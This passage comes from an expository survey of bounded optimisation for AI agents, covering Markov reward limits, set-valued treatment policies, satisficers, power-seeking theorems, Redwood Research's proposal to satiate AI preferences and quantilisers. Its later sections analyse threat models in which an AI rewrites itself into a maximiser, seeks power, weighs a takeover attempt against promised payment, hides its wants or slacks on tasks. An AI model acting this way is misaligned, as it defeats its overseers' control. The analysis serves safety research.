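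Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a stricter test. They require a reward to rank all policies in the intended order, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. A suitable reward always exists if the designer wants only one particular policy to be optimal and that policy always takes the same action in the same state. They prove that one reward can replace several only when the designer wants a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out giving one reward lexical priority over another. It also rules out maximising one reward on condition that another reaches a threshold, and even merely dividing policies into those that reach a threshold and those that don't.

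The last result shows a difference between single choices and sequences. For single choices, applying a fixed threshold is equivalent to maximising a capped value. Whole policies can also be ranked by a capped value, but no Markov reward can produce that ranking. A policy's value under a Markov reward is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the agent is expected to collect it. If this sum were equal for all policies on one side of a threshold, it would also be equal for all policies on the other side, at least when policies can randomise.

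Skalse and Abate also prove that, at discount factors of 0.5 or more, no Markov reward can make an agent cautious about its total in the way economists usually model caution. For example, a designer might prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has already earned, and the current state may not record that. As with the tablets, this problem can disappear in an environment where each state reveals everything that led up to it.

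Another kind of task depends on what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and reward the agent accordingly, but no single reward works in every environment. These limits all apply to Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate point to existing learning algorithms that handle thresholds, priorities and caution directly.

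### How small permissions add up

A designer can keep an ordinary reward and have a program calculate a set of allowed actions for each state, instead of building permissions into the reward. The result is called a set-valued policy. Researchers developed such policies largely for medicine, where a program advises and a person decides. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) points out that several treatments may be almost equally good for survival, so clinicians and patients can choose among them by side effects or preference. The paper's algorithm learns these sets from experience, without first building a model of how patients respond.

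An obvious approach is to apply the margin rule in every state and allow each action whose value is within 0.1 of the best. The value of an action normally assumes that the agent will act optimally afterwards, but an agent with permission to lose a little now has the same permission at the next step. Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, express the total loss L from a state s as

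L(s) = max over allowed actions a of [ℓ(s,a) + γ × the expected value of L at the next state],

where ℓ(s,a) is the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally from then on. If ℓ is never more than 0.1, the largest total loss is at most 0.1 plus γ times itself. With a discount factor of 0.95, this gives

L ≤ 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2.

An agent can lose the full amount. Suppose that every step offers a reward of 1 or 0.9 and that the choice affects nothing else. Always taking 1 is worth 20 in total and always taking 0.9 is worth 18, so an agent that gives up only 0.1 at each step can lose 2 overall. To keep the total loss within 0.1, the designer would have to limit each loss to 0.005.

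### Guarantees for the worst permitted choices

Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, deal with this by valuing a set-valued policy as if the user always made the worst permitted choice:

W(s) = min over allowed actions a of [r(s,a) + γ × the expected value of W at the next state],

where r(s,a) is the average reward for action a in state s. They require W to be at least 1 − ε times the best possible value in every state. With ε at 0.05, for instance, no sequence of permitted choices can cost more than 5% of the best value on average. Checking a given set is no harder than ordinary optimisation. The program removes the forbidden actions, reverses the sign of every reward and looks for the best policy, which is the worst one in terms of the original rewards. Song and Marrero add that the guarantee also covers users who choose at random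 or who choose differently each time they return to a state.

Milani Fard and Pineau tested set-valued advice on people navigating the web. Those who received hints from a set-valued policy did better than people without hints and better than the computer alone. This supports the idea that a user may have knowledge the program lacks, in which case a list of good options is more useful than a single instruction.

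There may be no unique largest set of permissions. Suppose an agent makes two choices in a row, each between a reward of 10 and a reward of 9.4, and may lose at most 1 in total. The designer can allow the 9.4 at the first choice or at the second, but not at both, because the agent could then lose 1.2. Either set of permissions is as large as possible. So whether the 9.4 is permissible at the first choice depends on what the designer allows at the second, as well as on the size of the loss.

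Milani Fard and Pineau describe a cautious rule that avoids this ambiguity by assuming later choices will always use their full allowance. With a total limit of 2 and a discount factor of 0.95, the same reasoning allows a loss of 0.1 at each step. The rule produces only one set, but it can leave out actions that would have been safe to add.

### Why the most permissive set is hard to find

Engineers who design controllers for machines face a similar problem. They usually start from a fixed requirement, such as a maximum journey time, and want to forbid as little as possible. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that must cross a small area while a second robot may get in its way. The fastest plan takes 3.5 moves on average. If the limit is 5 moves, the controller can allow the robot to set off either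 south or east, and needs to forbid only one action, a move north from a later position. If the limit is 16, it can allow every action.

Dräger and colleagues assign a penalty to forbidding each action and look for the set of forbidden actions with the lowest total penalty that still guarantees the requirement. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, in which a traveller must pack the most valuable collection of items without exceeding a weight limit. A designer choosing permissions faces a similar task, since each extra permission has some value and uses up part of a limited allowance.

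They also found that a controller can sometimes be more permissive by choosing at random which actions to allow. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns 0, and the average must be at least 0.5. A fixed rule must always forbid the second action. A controller that forbids it only half the time still guarantees an average of 0.5, even if the user takes the second action whenever it is allowed.

Milani Fard and Pineau had suspected that finding the largest set was hard for their problem too, but had no proof. Song and Marrero prove that it is hard when some permissions count for more than others. They leave open whether it is still hard when every permission counts equally.

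### Permissions under an uncertain model

The methods described so far require exact probabilities for each action's possible next states. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, give each probability as an interval and look for the largest set of allowed actions that meets a fixed requirement for all values in those intervals. In their example, a robot can approach its goal by a fast, risky action or a slower one that it has to use twice. If the robot must succeed with a probability of at least 0.65 and each probability could be off by up to 0.1, only the fast action is allowed. Both actions become permissible if the possible error is reduced to 0.05 or the requirement is lowered to 0.6. Neither change affects what the actions do, so whether the slower one is permitted depends partly on how precisely the designer knows the probabilities.

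Song and Marrero replace the fixed requirement with a limit on the loss compared with the best policy. This limit is harder to check because the best policy may differ between plausible models. For each model, they compare the best achievable value with the value of the worst permitted choices under that model. The difference must stay within the limit for every model and in every state.

They prove that checking whether some model breaks the limit is NP-hard when the probabilities vary independently, even if the policy allows only one action in each state. Testing only the extreme values of the probabilities isn't enough. In one three-state example, the largest loss at the extremes is about 1.43, but a model in between gives about 1.63.

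Their method therefore calculates an upper bound on the loss, which is easier to find than the exact figure. It starts with a policy whose bound is within the limit, tries adding one action at a time, and keeps each action only if the new bound is still within the limit. The result is always safe under the models considered, though adding actions in a different order might have produced a larger set. On 30 very small test problems, the method certified a policy in 26 and found the largest possible set each time. In the other four, its bound was too loose to certify any policy.

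Uncertainty about rewards or probabilities can leave an agent with no choice between actions. Song and Marrero created 432 artificial problems, most of them with rewards or probabilities that could vary independently. Their methods certified all 48 problems without uncertainty, but none of the uncertain problems with eight or more states. The methods failed on 345 problems, and for 244 of these Song and Marrero proved that no policy could meet the limit, not even one that allowed only one action in each state.

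The prospects are better when the same unknown quantity affects several actions. If two treatments both depend on a patient's future blood pressure, comparing them under the same forecast cancels much of the uncertainty. In one small example, this comparison reduced the bound on the loss from about 0.21 to 0.01, which is the true loss. To use it, Song and Marrero divide the range of possible forecasts into regions, bound the loss within each region, and make sure the regions cover the whole range.

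### Choosing treatments for high blood pressure

They applied this method to models of 4,590 patients from a national health survey, who represent 66.5 million Americans. The patients were aged 40 to 60 and had not reported a heart attack or stroke. Each year for ten years, a doctor could choose from up to 196 combinations of drugs, including no treatment. The program measured outcomes in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year of full health as 1 and a year of poorer health as less. The unknowns were each patient's future systolic blood pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol. For each measure, a single unknown number determined how far above or below the forecast it would be in all later years, within a set band.

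For about half of these adults, the safety rules never allowed any option except no treatment. The main results concern the other roughly 32.0 million, who had at least two options at some point. Song and Marrero set the loss limit at 0.03 QALYs, or about eleven days of full health.

| Result | Share of the 32.0 million |
|---|---|
| Certified plan with a choice of treatments | 93.6% |
| Certified plan with no choice | 0.7% |
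| No plan can meet the limit | 3.4% |
| Unresolved | 2.2% |

The first row represents 30.0 million people, or about 45% of the adults in the study. The median patient in this group had 3.45 permitted treatments, on average over the years and states of health in the model. Some patients had a choice only in later years.

Allowing for uncertain forecasts made a large difference. Song and Marrero also built plans with the same loss limit but treated each patient's central forecast as certain. When they tested these plans against the full range of forecasts, only 0.2% of adults had a plan that stayed within the limit. For the plans that failed, the median worst loss was 0.30 QALYs, ten times the limit. A set of treatments that are all good enough under one forecast can therefore include some that lose far too many QALYs under another.

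Patients with moderately high blood pressure (systolic 140 to 159) but a low risk of heart disease (below 0.5% a year) had the least freedom, and 64.1% of them had a certified choice. For such patients, few drugs are best under some forecasts and intensive treatment is best under others, so a single plan may not be close to the best under all of them. Wider forecast bands also reduced choice. In a sample of 244 patients, at least 234 had a certified choice with the original bands and at least 155 when the bands were twice as wide.

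For patients with a certified choice, Song and Marrero compared several ways of choosing among the permitted treatments. These averages assume that the central forecast is correct:

| How the doctor and patient choose | QALYs given up | Expected changes of treatment in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected QALYs | 0 | 4.03 |
| Fewest drugs at each point | 0.0030 | 3.40 |
| Fewest changes of treatment | 0.0023 | about 2.4 |

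Choosing fewer drugs or fewer changes lost patients about one day of full health on average. Even the worst permitted choices lost them an average of only 0.0067 QALYs, or about two and a half days, compared with the best possible plan. They still did better than the 2017 American treatment guidelines, by an average of 0.066 QALYs. All these figures are predictions from a model that treats the effects of the drugs as known, and nobody has tested whether doctors would use the choices well.

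Song and Marrero based the limit of 0.03 on research into the smallest clinically important difference in a standard health score, assuming that the difference lasts for a year, rather than deriving it from the optimisation. Given that limit, a program built to optimise can produce permissions. It works out the best achievable health under each forecast and then adds as many treatments as it can certify. The permissions are useful because a doctor and patient make the final choice, perhaps for reasons that QALYs leave out. If the program made that choice itself and maximised expected QALYs, it would follow the first row of the table and, except in a tie, never use the other treatments it had permitted.

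## Arguments about capable agents with a good-enough threshold

The blood-pressure program lists acceptable treatments, and a doctor and patient choose one. A more capable agent might have to choose for itself, from plans that include gathering resources, building other machines or rewriting its own program. To keep it from going to extremes, a designer could give it a goal it can complete or a standard it can meet. These two designs go wrong in different ways, although they sound similar.

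### A capped goal and a threshold on expected value

Suppose an agent's goal is to make at least 100 items. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so a 101st item adds no value. Under the modest plan, the agent runs one machine for a week and succeeds with probability 0.99. Under the extreme plan, it seizes every factory within reach as insurance against breakdowns and succeeds with probability 0.9999.

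A capped-goal agent maximises the expected value of its capped goal. A threshold agent accepts any plan whose expected value reaches a fixed level, here 0.95.

| Design | Modest plan (0.99) | Extreme plan (0.9999) |
|---|---|---|
| Capped goal, maximised | forbidden | required |
| Threshold of 0.95 | merely permissible | merely permissible |

Capping an agent's goal limits how many items are worth making, but the agent can nearly always make success a little more certain. The entry *soft optimizer* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes an agent whose only goal is that at least one car is pink. If spending more energy always makes success slightly more likely, the agent's best plan is to use all the energy it can get. Penalising surplus items doesn't help, because an agent whose goal is exactly 100 items can always count them again to be more certain.

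A threshold agent can also accept long shots, because it looks only at the average. If its threshold is an expected total of 9 paperclips, it will accept one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, since that averages 10. A designer can rule out such long shots by capping the goal and then setting a threshold on the capped goal, as in the 100-item example, but the extreme plan still meets the threshold.

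Penalising effort would change the capped-goal agent's choice. If the extreme plan carried an extra penalty of 0.02 on the same scale, the agent would have to take the modest one. Its restraint would then depend on whether the designer had measured effort correctly. *soft optimizer* warns that an agent told to keep its impact low may try as hard as possible to reduce its measured impact to zero, and could exploit any flaw in the measure to do so.

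### Armstrong's argument

The threshold agent seems the safer of the two, since it may at least take the modest plan. The researcher Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that this is little comfort if the agent can modify itself. He starts from the inequality

E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a threshold agent for U exists),

where U is the value that both agents care about and E is its expected amount. A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected U, and a threshold agent sometimes doesn't. (Armstrong excepts cases where others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) So if a threshold agent has some strategy that meets its standard, it could also meet the standard by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the strategy to its new self. If the strategy is complicated and the rewrite is simple, the rewrite is the easier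 route. Armstrong concluded that we should assume threshold agents are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers find a very reliable way to forbid the move.

The inequality shows that the rewrite would meet the threshold, but not that the agent has to choose it. Armstrong expects the agent to take the easier route, but the threshold rule doesn't favour easier options. One reader objected that an agent whose prospects are already good enough could be content to stay as it is. Armstrong replied that if staying the same were always enough, the agent would never get anything done. That seems right, but it shows only that the agent must do something, and carrying out the modest plan would satisfy that requirement.

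Armstrong made the point more precisely in a later piece, *Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017). If a maximiser picks plan p over plan q because p has the higher expected value, then p reaches the threshold whenever q does. So as long as some plan reaches the threshold, whatever a maximiser would do is permissible for a threshold agent. But a plan can reach the threshold without being the best, so becoming a maximiser is generally permissible but not required.

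### When the change is required

A reader of the 2011 piece found a case in which the agent has no other choice. Sally wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips. She is about to appear on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she turns them down.

If Sally remains a threshold agent and wins the toss, she will take the 9, because it is good enough. Her expected total before the toss is therefore (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her standard. A maximiser would hold out for the 10, so her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Sally can meet her standard only by becoming a maximiser before the toss, or at least by binding herself to refuse the 9.

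The example depends on two features. First, Sally must be liable to take the first satisfactory prize, the 9. Her rule also allows her to refuse it, since 10 is satisfactory too, but even a small chance of accepting it would bring her expected total below 9. Second, her threshold equals the most she can expect, so it leaves her no slack at the start. If she needed only 8.5, she could stay as she was.

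An agent that chose a complete strategy at the outset and kept to it would plan to refuse the 9. Armstrong concluded that such an agent already behaves like a maximiser. Another reader replied that it does so only when the best strategy is the only one that meets the threshold. When several strategies meet it, the agent can use whatever rule it already had for picking among them. This description seems better, and it limits the original argument, because a threshold forces an agent to maximise only to the extent that the threshold is hard to meet.

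Other readers replied that Sally should value any number of paperclips above 9 as if it were 9. She would then have no reason to rewrite herself, because she would expect 8.5 whether or not she did. Armstrong pointed out that this makes her a capped-goal agent, which is already a maximiser. He and the reader who pressed this objection agreed that they were arguing about what "satisficer" should mean.

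### What a permission lets through

A self-rewrite can be a serious risk even if it is merely permissible. *soft optimizer* describes satisficing as consistent on reflection but not stable, because a threshold agent approves of building either another threshold agent or a maximiser. (Armstrong disputes even the consistency in *not all non maximisers become maximisers*, because an agent in a position like Sally's would prefer not to remain what it is.) Forbidding the agent to rewrite itself would not remove the risk, because it could build a separate maximiser, which might carry on after the agent was satisfied. Even within ordinary planning, taking the highest-ranked solution is at many steps as easy as taking a random good one.

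How likely any of this is depends on how the agent picks among the plans that pass, which the threshold does not specify. An agent that always took the plan needing the least work might often hand the job to a maximiser. An agent that took the plan with the fewest side effects probably would not, but then the safety would come from the side-effects criterion rather than the threshold.

Adding conditions to the threshold can have odd results. Armstrong considered requiring the agent never to let its expected value fall below the threshold. Once it had reached the threshold, such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

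He also examined agents that aim for a range. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance will remove one of them, and the agent must choose in advance which action it would take from each possible remaining pair, so that the average value lies between 4 and 6. Only two fixed plans succeed. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which averages 5, and the other makes the opposite choice each time. Neither plan could come from maximising, because the choices in both form a cycle.

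Requiring the agent to keep its chance of success between 0.95 and 0.995 would exclude the extreme factory plan. But the agent could follow that plan with probability 0.97 and otherwise do nothing, which would succeed about 97% of the time. Armstrong conceded that this design is not really better than a threshold, because the agent can always combine an extreme plan with deliberate inefficiency. According to *soft optimizer*, a quantiliser, which samples from the best fraction of a range of actions, does not treat rewriting itself as a maximiser as equally acceptable.

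### Retargetability

A threshold agent might also seek power without becoming a maximiser. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proved that, in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay active and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that this tendency does not depend on optimality.

Their simplest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible arrangements. A maximiser chooses the outcome worth 10. A threshold agent with a threshold of 3 picks with equal probability between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

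| Utility of death | Arrangements | Maximiser survives | Threshold agent survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | never | half the time |
| 5 | 2 | always | half the time |
| 0 | 2 | always | always |

Averaged over the six arrangements, both agents survive two-thirds of the time. An agent that ignored utility and picked one of the three outcomes at random would survive just as often, because two of the three outcomes require Pac-Man to survive. Lowering the agent's standard does not change that proportion.

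Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind this result retargetability. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one, and let p(A | u) be the probability that an agent with utility function u picks an outcome in A. The agent's decision rule is retargetable from A to B if some fixed way φ of swapping utilities between outcomes always reverses a choice that favours A:

if p(A | u) > p(B | u), then p(A | φ·u) < p(B | φ·u),

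where φ·u is the utility function after the swap. In the example, A is death and B is the two fruits. If a maximiser prefers death, exchanging the utilities of death and the cherry makes it prefer the cherry. Exchanging death and the apple works as well. An agent that always went left, whatever its utility function, would not be retargetable.

If n different swaps do this and never produce the same arrangement twice, each arrangement that favours A corresponds to its own set of n arrangements that favour B. So among all rearrangements of a given utility function, those that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. For the maximiser in the example, the ratio is four to two. For the threshold agent, two arrangements favour survival, four are neutral and none favours death.

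The theorem covers any rule that chooses by expected utility alone, including rules that minimise it. It assumes that B contains n copies of A, meaning that n different swaps each turn A into a part of B without changing the menu as a whole. It also assumes a threshold agent picks with equal probability among all the plans that pass. An agent that broke ties by using the fewest resources would not be choosing by expected utility alone, so the theorem would not apply to it. "Most" refers to a count of rearranged utility functions, not to the goals that designers are likely to choose.

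The agent must also be able to bring about the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli compare an agent that can do this to someone driving to a random destination, and one that cannot to someone turning the steering wheel at random. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an older learning algorithm never finds its way out of the first room, so changing the reward cannot make it leave. An algorithm that explores better can be redirected to treasure elsewhere, and for most rewards it will leave the room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable and will eventually, for most settings of the reward, produce agents that seek power in the real world. They add that the results are no cause for concern if an agent's goals match human interests, and do not apply if its decisions are not retargetable.

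### Whether the counting predicts anything

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects to drawing conclusions about real systems from counts like these. He mainly targets the 2021 theorem, but most of his objections apply equally to the later one. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of rearranging the moral values of these acts would make one of the last three best, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to harm her. Similarly, designers do not choose a reward function at random from its rearrangements, so the claim that they are likely to choose a bad one needs a separate argument.

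Thorstad also describes a variation called the Dreamland Problem. In the 2021 theorem, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so few reward functions favour it. Suppose the designers replace it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do nothing except count sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike. But this reply undermines the original argument, because it makes the agent's choice depend on how it values states rather than on how many there are. If the defender instead accepts that agents would go to Dreamland, the designers have an easy way to keep them harmless.

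Keeping options open is also much less extreme than taking control of humanity. Thorstad notes that most people sometimes pursue money, but few would rob a bank for it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends the criticism to informal arguments and finds that neither these arguments nor the theorems support a claim strong enough to show that AI poses an existential risk.

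These objections show that the theorems should not be used as forecasts. But Turner and Tadepalli's result still gives reason to doubt that a lower standard is enough to make an agent safe. If an agent chooses only by expected utility and picks with equal probability among the plans that meet the threshold, whether it reaches a harmful outcome depends on which outcomes its goal favours and how many of each kind it can reach. Thorstad's reply, that designers can choose the goal with care, does not rely on the threshold.

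In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a more general version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. He considers agents that face a finite tree of choices and chance events, and draws their utility functions at random in a way that favours no outcome over another and rules out no utility function. He concludes that the claim has some truth but may have little predictive value, because we often can't say which of two options gives more power without knowing what the agent wants. Whether a library key is more useful than a workshop key, for example, depends on the holder's aims. The claim has more predictive value when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since an option that puts almost every outcome within reach is better for almost any goal.

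Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. A maximiser always has a reason to take the more powerful option if that option gives it a better chance of reaching its goal. A threshold agent that can already meet its standard with a modest plan has no such reason, even when near-absolute power is available. Its rule would allow it to seize that power but not require it to.

### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

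Another approach is to accept that an AI may maximise and try to leave it little to gain by misbehaving. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in 2026 by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, addresses the risk that training can give an AI wants that nobody intended, such as a wish for high scores. Some of these wants take very little to satisfy. The paper proposes that developers satisfy them as long as they do not catch the AI undermining their control. It compares such wants to hunger, which does not make someone a bad person but can lead almost anyone to steal if there is no honest way to eat.

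Developers first have to find out how much reward is enough. They fix a neutral outcome that the AI gets if they catch it misbehaving. They then look for a reward S, such as a guaranteed high score, that the AI values about as much as a 99% chance of the outcome it most wants among those that are easy to provide, and a 1% chance of the neutral outcome. During normal use, the AI receives S for every task on which it appears to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

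To see how this affects its choices, count the neutral outcome as 0 and the AI's favourite cheap outcome as 1, so that S is worth 0.99. If the AI thinks developers will pay with probability c, cooperating is worth 0.99c. An attempt to seize control that succeeds with probability p is worth at most p, provided that the AI wants nothing more ambitious. It should therefore cooperate whenever

p < 0.99c.

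An AI that is 90% sure of payment should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above about 89%. If it is only 50% sure of payment, a chance of success of about 50% is enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

This AI is still a capped-goal agent, and cooperation is required of it, not merely permitted. It differs from the agent in the factory example because it has something to lose. If designers caught the extreme plan 1% of the time and the agent then got nothing, the plan's expected value would drop from 0.9999 to 0.9899, slightly below the modest plan's.

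Redwood Research thinks the biggest obstacle is probably identifying what the AI wants. An AI might hide its wants for fear of disapproval, or suspect that the offer is only a test. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model mostly denied having preferences of its own. Some wants also sound easy to satisfy but are not. For example, an AI might want high scores only because they increase its influence over future models, in which case no harmless offer will satisfy it.

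The proposal could also make matters worse. If nine-tenths of an AI's unintended motivation is a wish for high scores and the rest is a wish for power, satisfying the wish for high scores could leave the wish for power to determine its behaviour. Developers might be too quick to dismiss strange behaviour as a harmless quirk. The AI might overestimate its chance of a successful takeover, and an AI vastly more powerful than humanity could be right to expect success.

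A satisfied AI might also become lazy, for instance by giving up after its code fails a test for the tenth time. Further training could restore its effort, but perhaps only by making it care more about success and less about losing the payment. But Redwood Research suggests that an AI which no longer needs to pursue high scores might do more honest work on tasks that people cannot easily check. Developers can measure the effect on performance before they use the method widely, but it is much harder to test whether any ambitious motives remain.

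A designer might also get behaviour that looks like satisficing by giving an agent several competing goals, each with diminishing returns. Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between two projects and maximises √x + √y, where x and y are the hours it spends on each. It will spend 50 hours on each. Someone watching only the first project would see the agent stop after 50 hours and might conclude that it considered that enough. Both features are necessary, because with a single goal the agent would spend all 100 hours on it, and with two goals but no diminishing returns it would spend them all on whichever was worth more per hour.

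The agent still has no merely permissible options, because a 60–40 split scores 14.07, which is below the maximum, and is therefore forbidden. It stops at 50 hours on each project only because its hours are limited. With 10,000 hours it would spend 5,000 on each, so it has as much reason as any maximiser to acquire more hours. Balancing the two goals does not protect anything the designer left out of the sum.

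## Proofs about choosing at random among good options

A threshold doesn't specify how an agent picks among the plans that pass, and much of the agent's safety depends on how it picks. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described an agent whose design specifies this. The designer supplies a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the probability that a person would take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected value and, starting from the best, keeps actions until their base probabilities add up to a fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

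Taylor called this agent a quantiliser. If q is 0.1, it samples from the best 10% of what the base distribution would produce. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the actions the distribution includes.

Suppose the menu is A, B, C and D, with values 10, 9.5, 7 and 2, and each option has a base probability of 0.25. With q at 0.5, the quantiliser picks A and B half the time each, and C and D are forbidden. With q at 0.3, A takes up 0.25 of the 0.3 and B takes up the remaining 0.05, so the quantiliser picks A about 83% of the time and B about 17%.

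The rule's cut-off depends on how common the good options are. If the options on every smaller menu are also equally likely, the rule breaks both consistency conditions for single choices. When q is 0.5, it allows B from the full menu but not from {A, B}, which violates contraction. It allows both B and C from {B, C, D}, but when A is added it still allows B and forbids C, which violates strong expansion.

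### The bound on expected harm

Let b(a) be the base probability of action a, and p(a) the probability that the quantiliser takes it. The quantiliser drops the actions below the cut-off and divides the probabilities of those above it by q. An action right at the cut-off may get less. So for every action,

p(a) ≤ b(a)/q.

Now suppose each action has some cost c(a) that the agent's values leave out, and that the cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

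Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ b(a)c(a).

The quantiliser's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If q is 0.01 and the base distribution has an expected harm of 0.001, the quantiliser's is at most 0.1. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

If the cost is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, a bound of 0.1 allows the risk of disaster to rise from one in a thousand to one in ten. That happens if every disaster lies among the top 1% of actions, as it might if disastrous shortcuts score well.

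The same inequality limits how often a quantiliser hands its work to a maximiser, whereas a threshold agent may do so freely. If building a maximiser has a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 builds one at most once in ten thousand choices. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, gives this as an advantage over ordinary satisficing.

### Why the probabilities are required

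Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same limit. Suppose a designer insists that the agent's expected cost must never exceed 1/q times the base distribution's, whatever the cost turns out to be. One possible cost falls entirely on a single action, so this demand already implies p(a) ≤ b(a)/q for each action. The problem is then to

maximise Σ p(a)v(a), subject to p(a) ≤ b(a)/q for every a.

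The solution is to give the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantiliser does exactly this. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem more important than the general idea, shared by other methods, of keeping an agent close to a safe policy.

Each action in the top fraction is merely permissible, but a quantiliser has to choose among them at random, and unless some actions tie in value, only one set of probabilities solves its problem. If the quantiliser with q at 0.5 always took A, it would take A four times as often as the base distribution does, and the guarantee holds only up to twice as often. The doctor with a certified list of treatments, by contrast, could pick any of them without exceeding the loss limit.

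So a quantiliser does knowingly take B when A is better. But it does this because a designer has chosen a limit on risk. The agent chooses a set of probabilities over its options, and it always chooses the best set that the limit allows.

Even q may be required. In Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, the value of an action has a stated part and a hidden part. Suppose that the hidden part is never positive, and that its average under the base distribution is no worse than −k. Then a quantiliser's true value is at least its average stated value minus k/q. If the stated values of actions drawn from the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction q averages 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed value is

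1 − q/2 − k/q.

The guaranteed value is highest when q = √(2k). With k at 0.001, the best q is about 0.045, which guarantees about 0.955. A q of 0.01 guarantees only 0.895, and pure imitation guarantees 0.499. The same formula determines when to stop looking at offers for a house, if k is the cost of each look. A designer who knew k could calculate q instead of choosing it arbitrarily, but hidden costs are by nature hard to measure.

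### Three weaknesses

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so it is only as good as that distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers the most natural source for one, a language model trained on human writing and asked how a good person would carry out the task. The model might instead describe the plan of someone who only believes they are good. As q falls, the agent selects less typical plans, which might be the work of a brilliant biologist on the best day of their life or of a deceptive AI imitating one. The author concludes that quantilising makes a model more powerful only to the extent that it makes the model more dangerous.

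A commenter replied that quantilisers are meant to be safer than a maximiser when the model they sample from is safe and the task doesn't need much selection. They were never meant to be safer than the model itself. Finding an action in the top millionth by plain sampling takes a million attempts on average, so the commenter suggested training a second model on the selected outputs to avoid repeating the search.

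The guarantee also depends on the hidden effects being harms. Everyday actions may also have large unmeasured benefits that cancel the harms in the average, and a quantiliser might keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey extends the bound to this case. If the hidden effect can be as high as +1 and averages −0.001 under the base distribution, a quantiliser with q at 0.01 could face an average hidden effect of −99.1. This would happen if all the actions below the cut-off had the full benefit and those above it had all the harm. The guarantee is therefore worthless when stated values lie between 0 and 1.

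Which strategy has the best guarantee depends on what the designer can assume about the hidden part:

| Hidden effect of an action | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Limited above, can be very harmful | quantiliser |
| Limited below, can be very beneficial | maximiser or imitator |
| Unlimited in both directions | imitator |

In the second row, there is a limit to how bad the outcome can be whatever the agent does, so the designer should either accept that worst case and maximise or keep to the known average. In the last row, any departure from the base distribution could be arbitrarily bad.

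Repeated use causes the third problem. A machine might do harm only if someone types a particular three-digit code. Typing digits at random would produce the code once in a thousand attempts. An agent that quantilises each digit separately with q at 0.1 always types the digit it values most. If those three digits form the code, it types the code every time, a thousand times as often as random typing would. An agent that ranked complete codes and sampled from the top 10% would type the harmful one at most once in a hundred attempts.

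Ranking complete plans restores the bound, but the number of plans grows very quickly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that the task can still be manageable when the hidden penalty attaches to individual steps. The best quantilising policy then needs only the current state and time, or only the state with the usual discounting. An algorithm can find this policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This result would cover the code only if the state recorded which digits the agent had already typed.

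### Picking the best of N samples

Developers of language models often use a simpler method with a similar bound. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a reference model, rates them with a reward model and returns the one with the highest rating. An answer can win only if the reference model produces it in at least one of the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its reference probability. So

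p(y) ≤ N × ref(y),

where ref(y) is the reference probability of answer y. This is the quantiliser's inequality with N in place of 1/q. Drawing 100 answers can raise an expected cost of 0.001 to at most 0.1.

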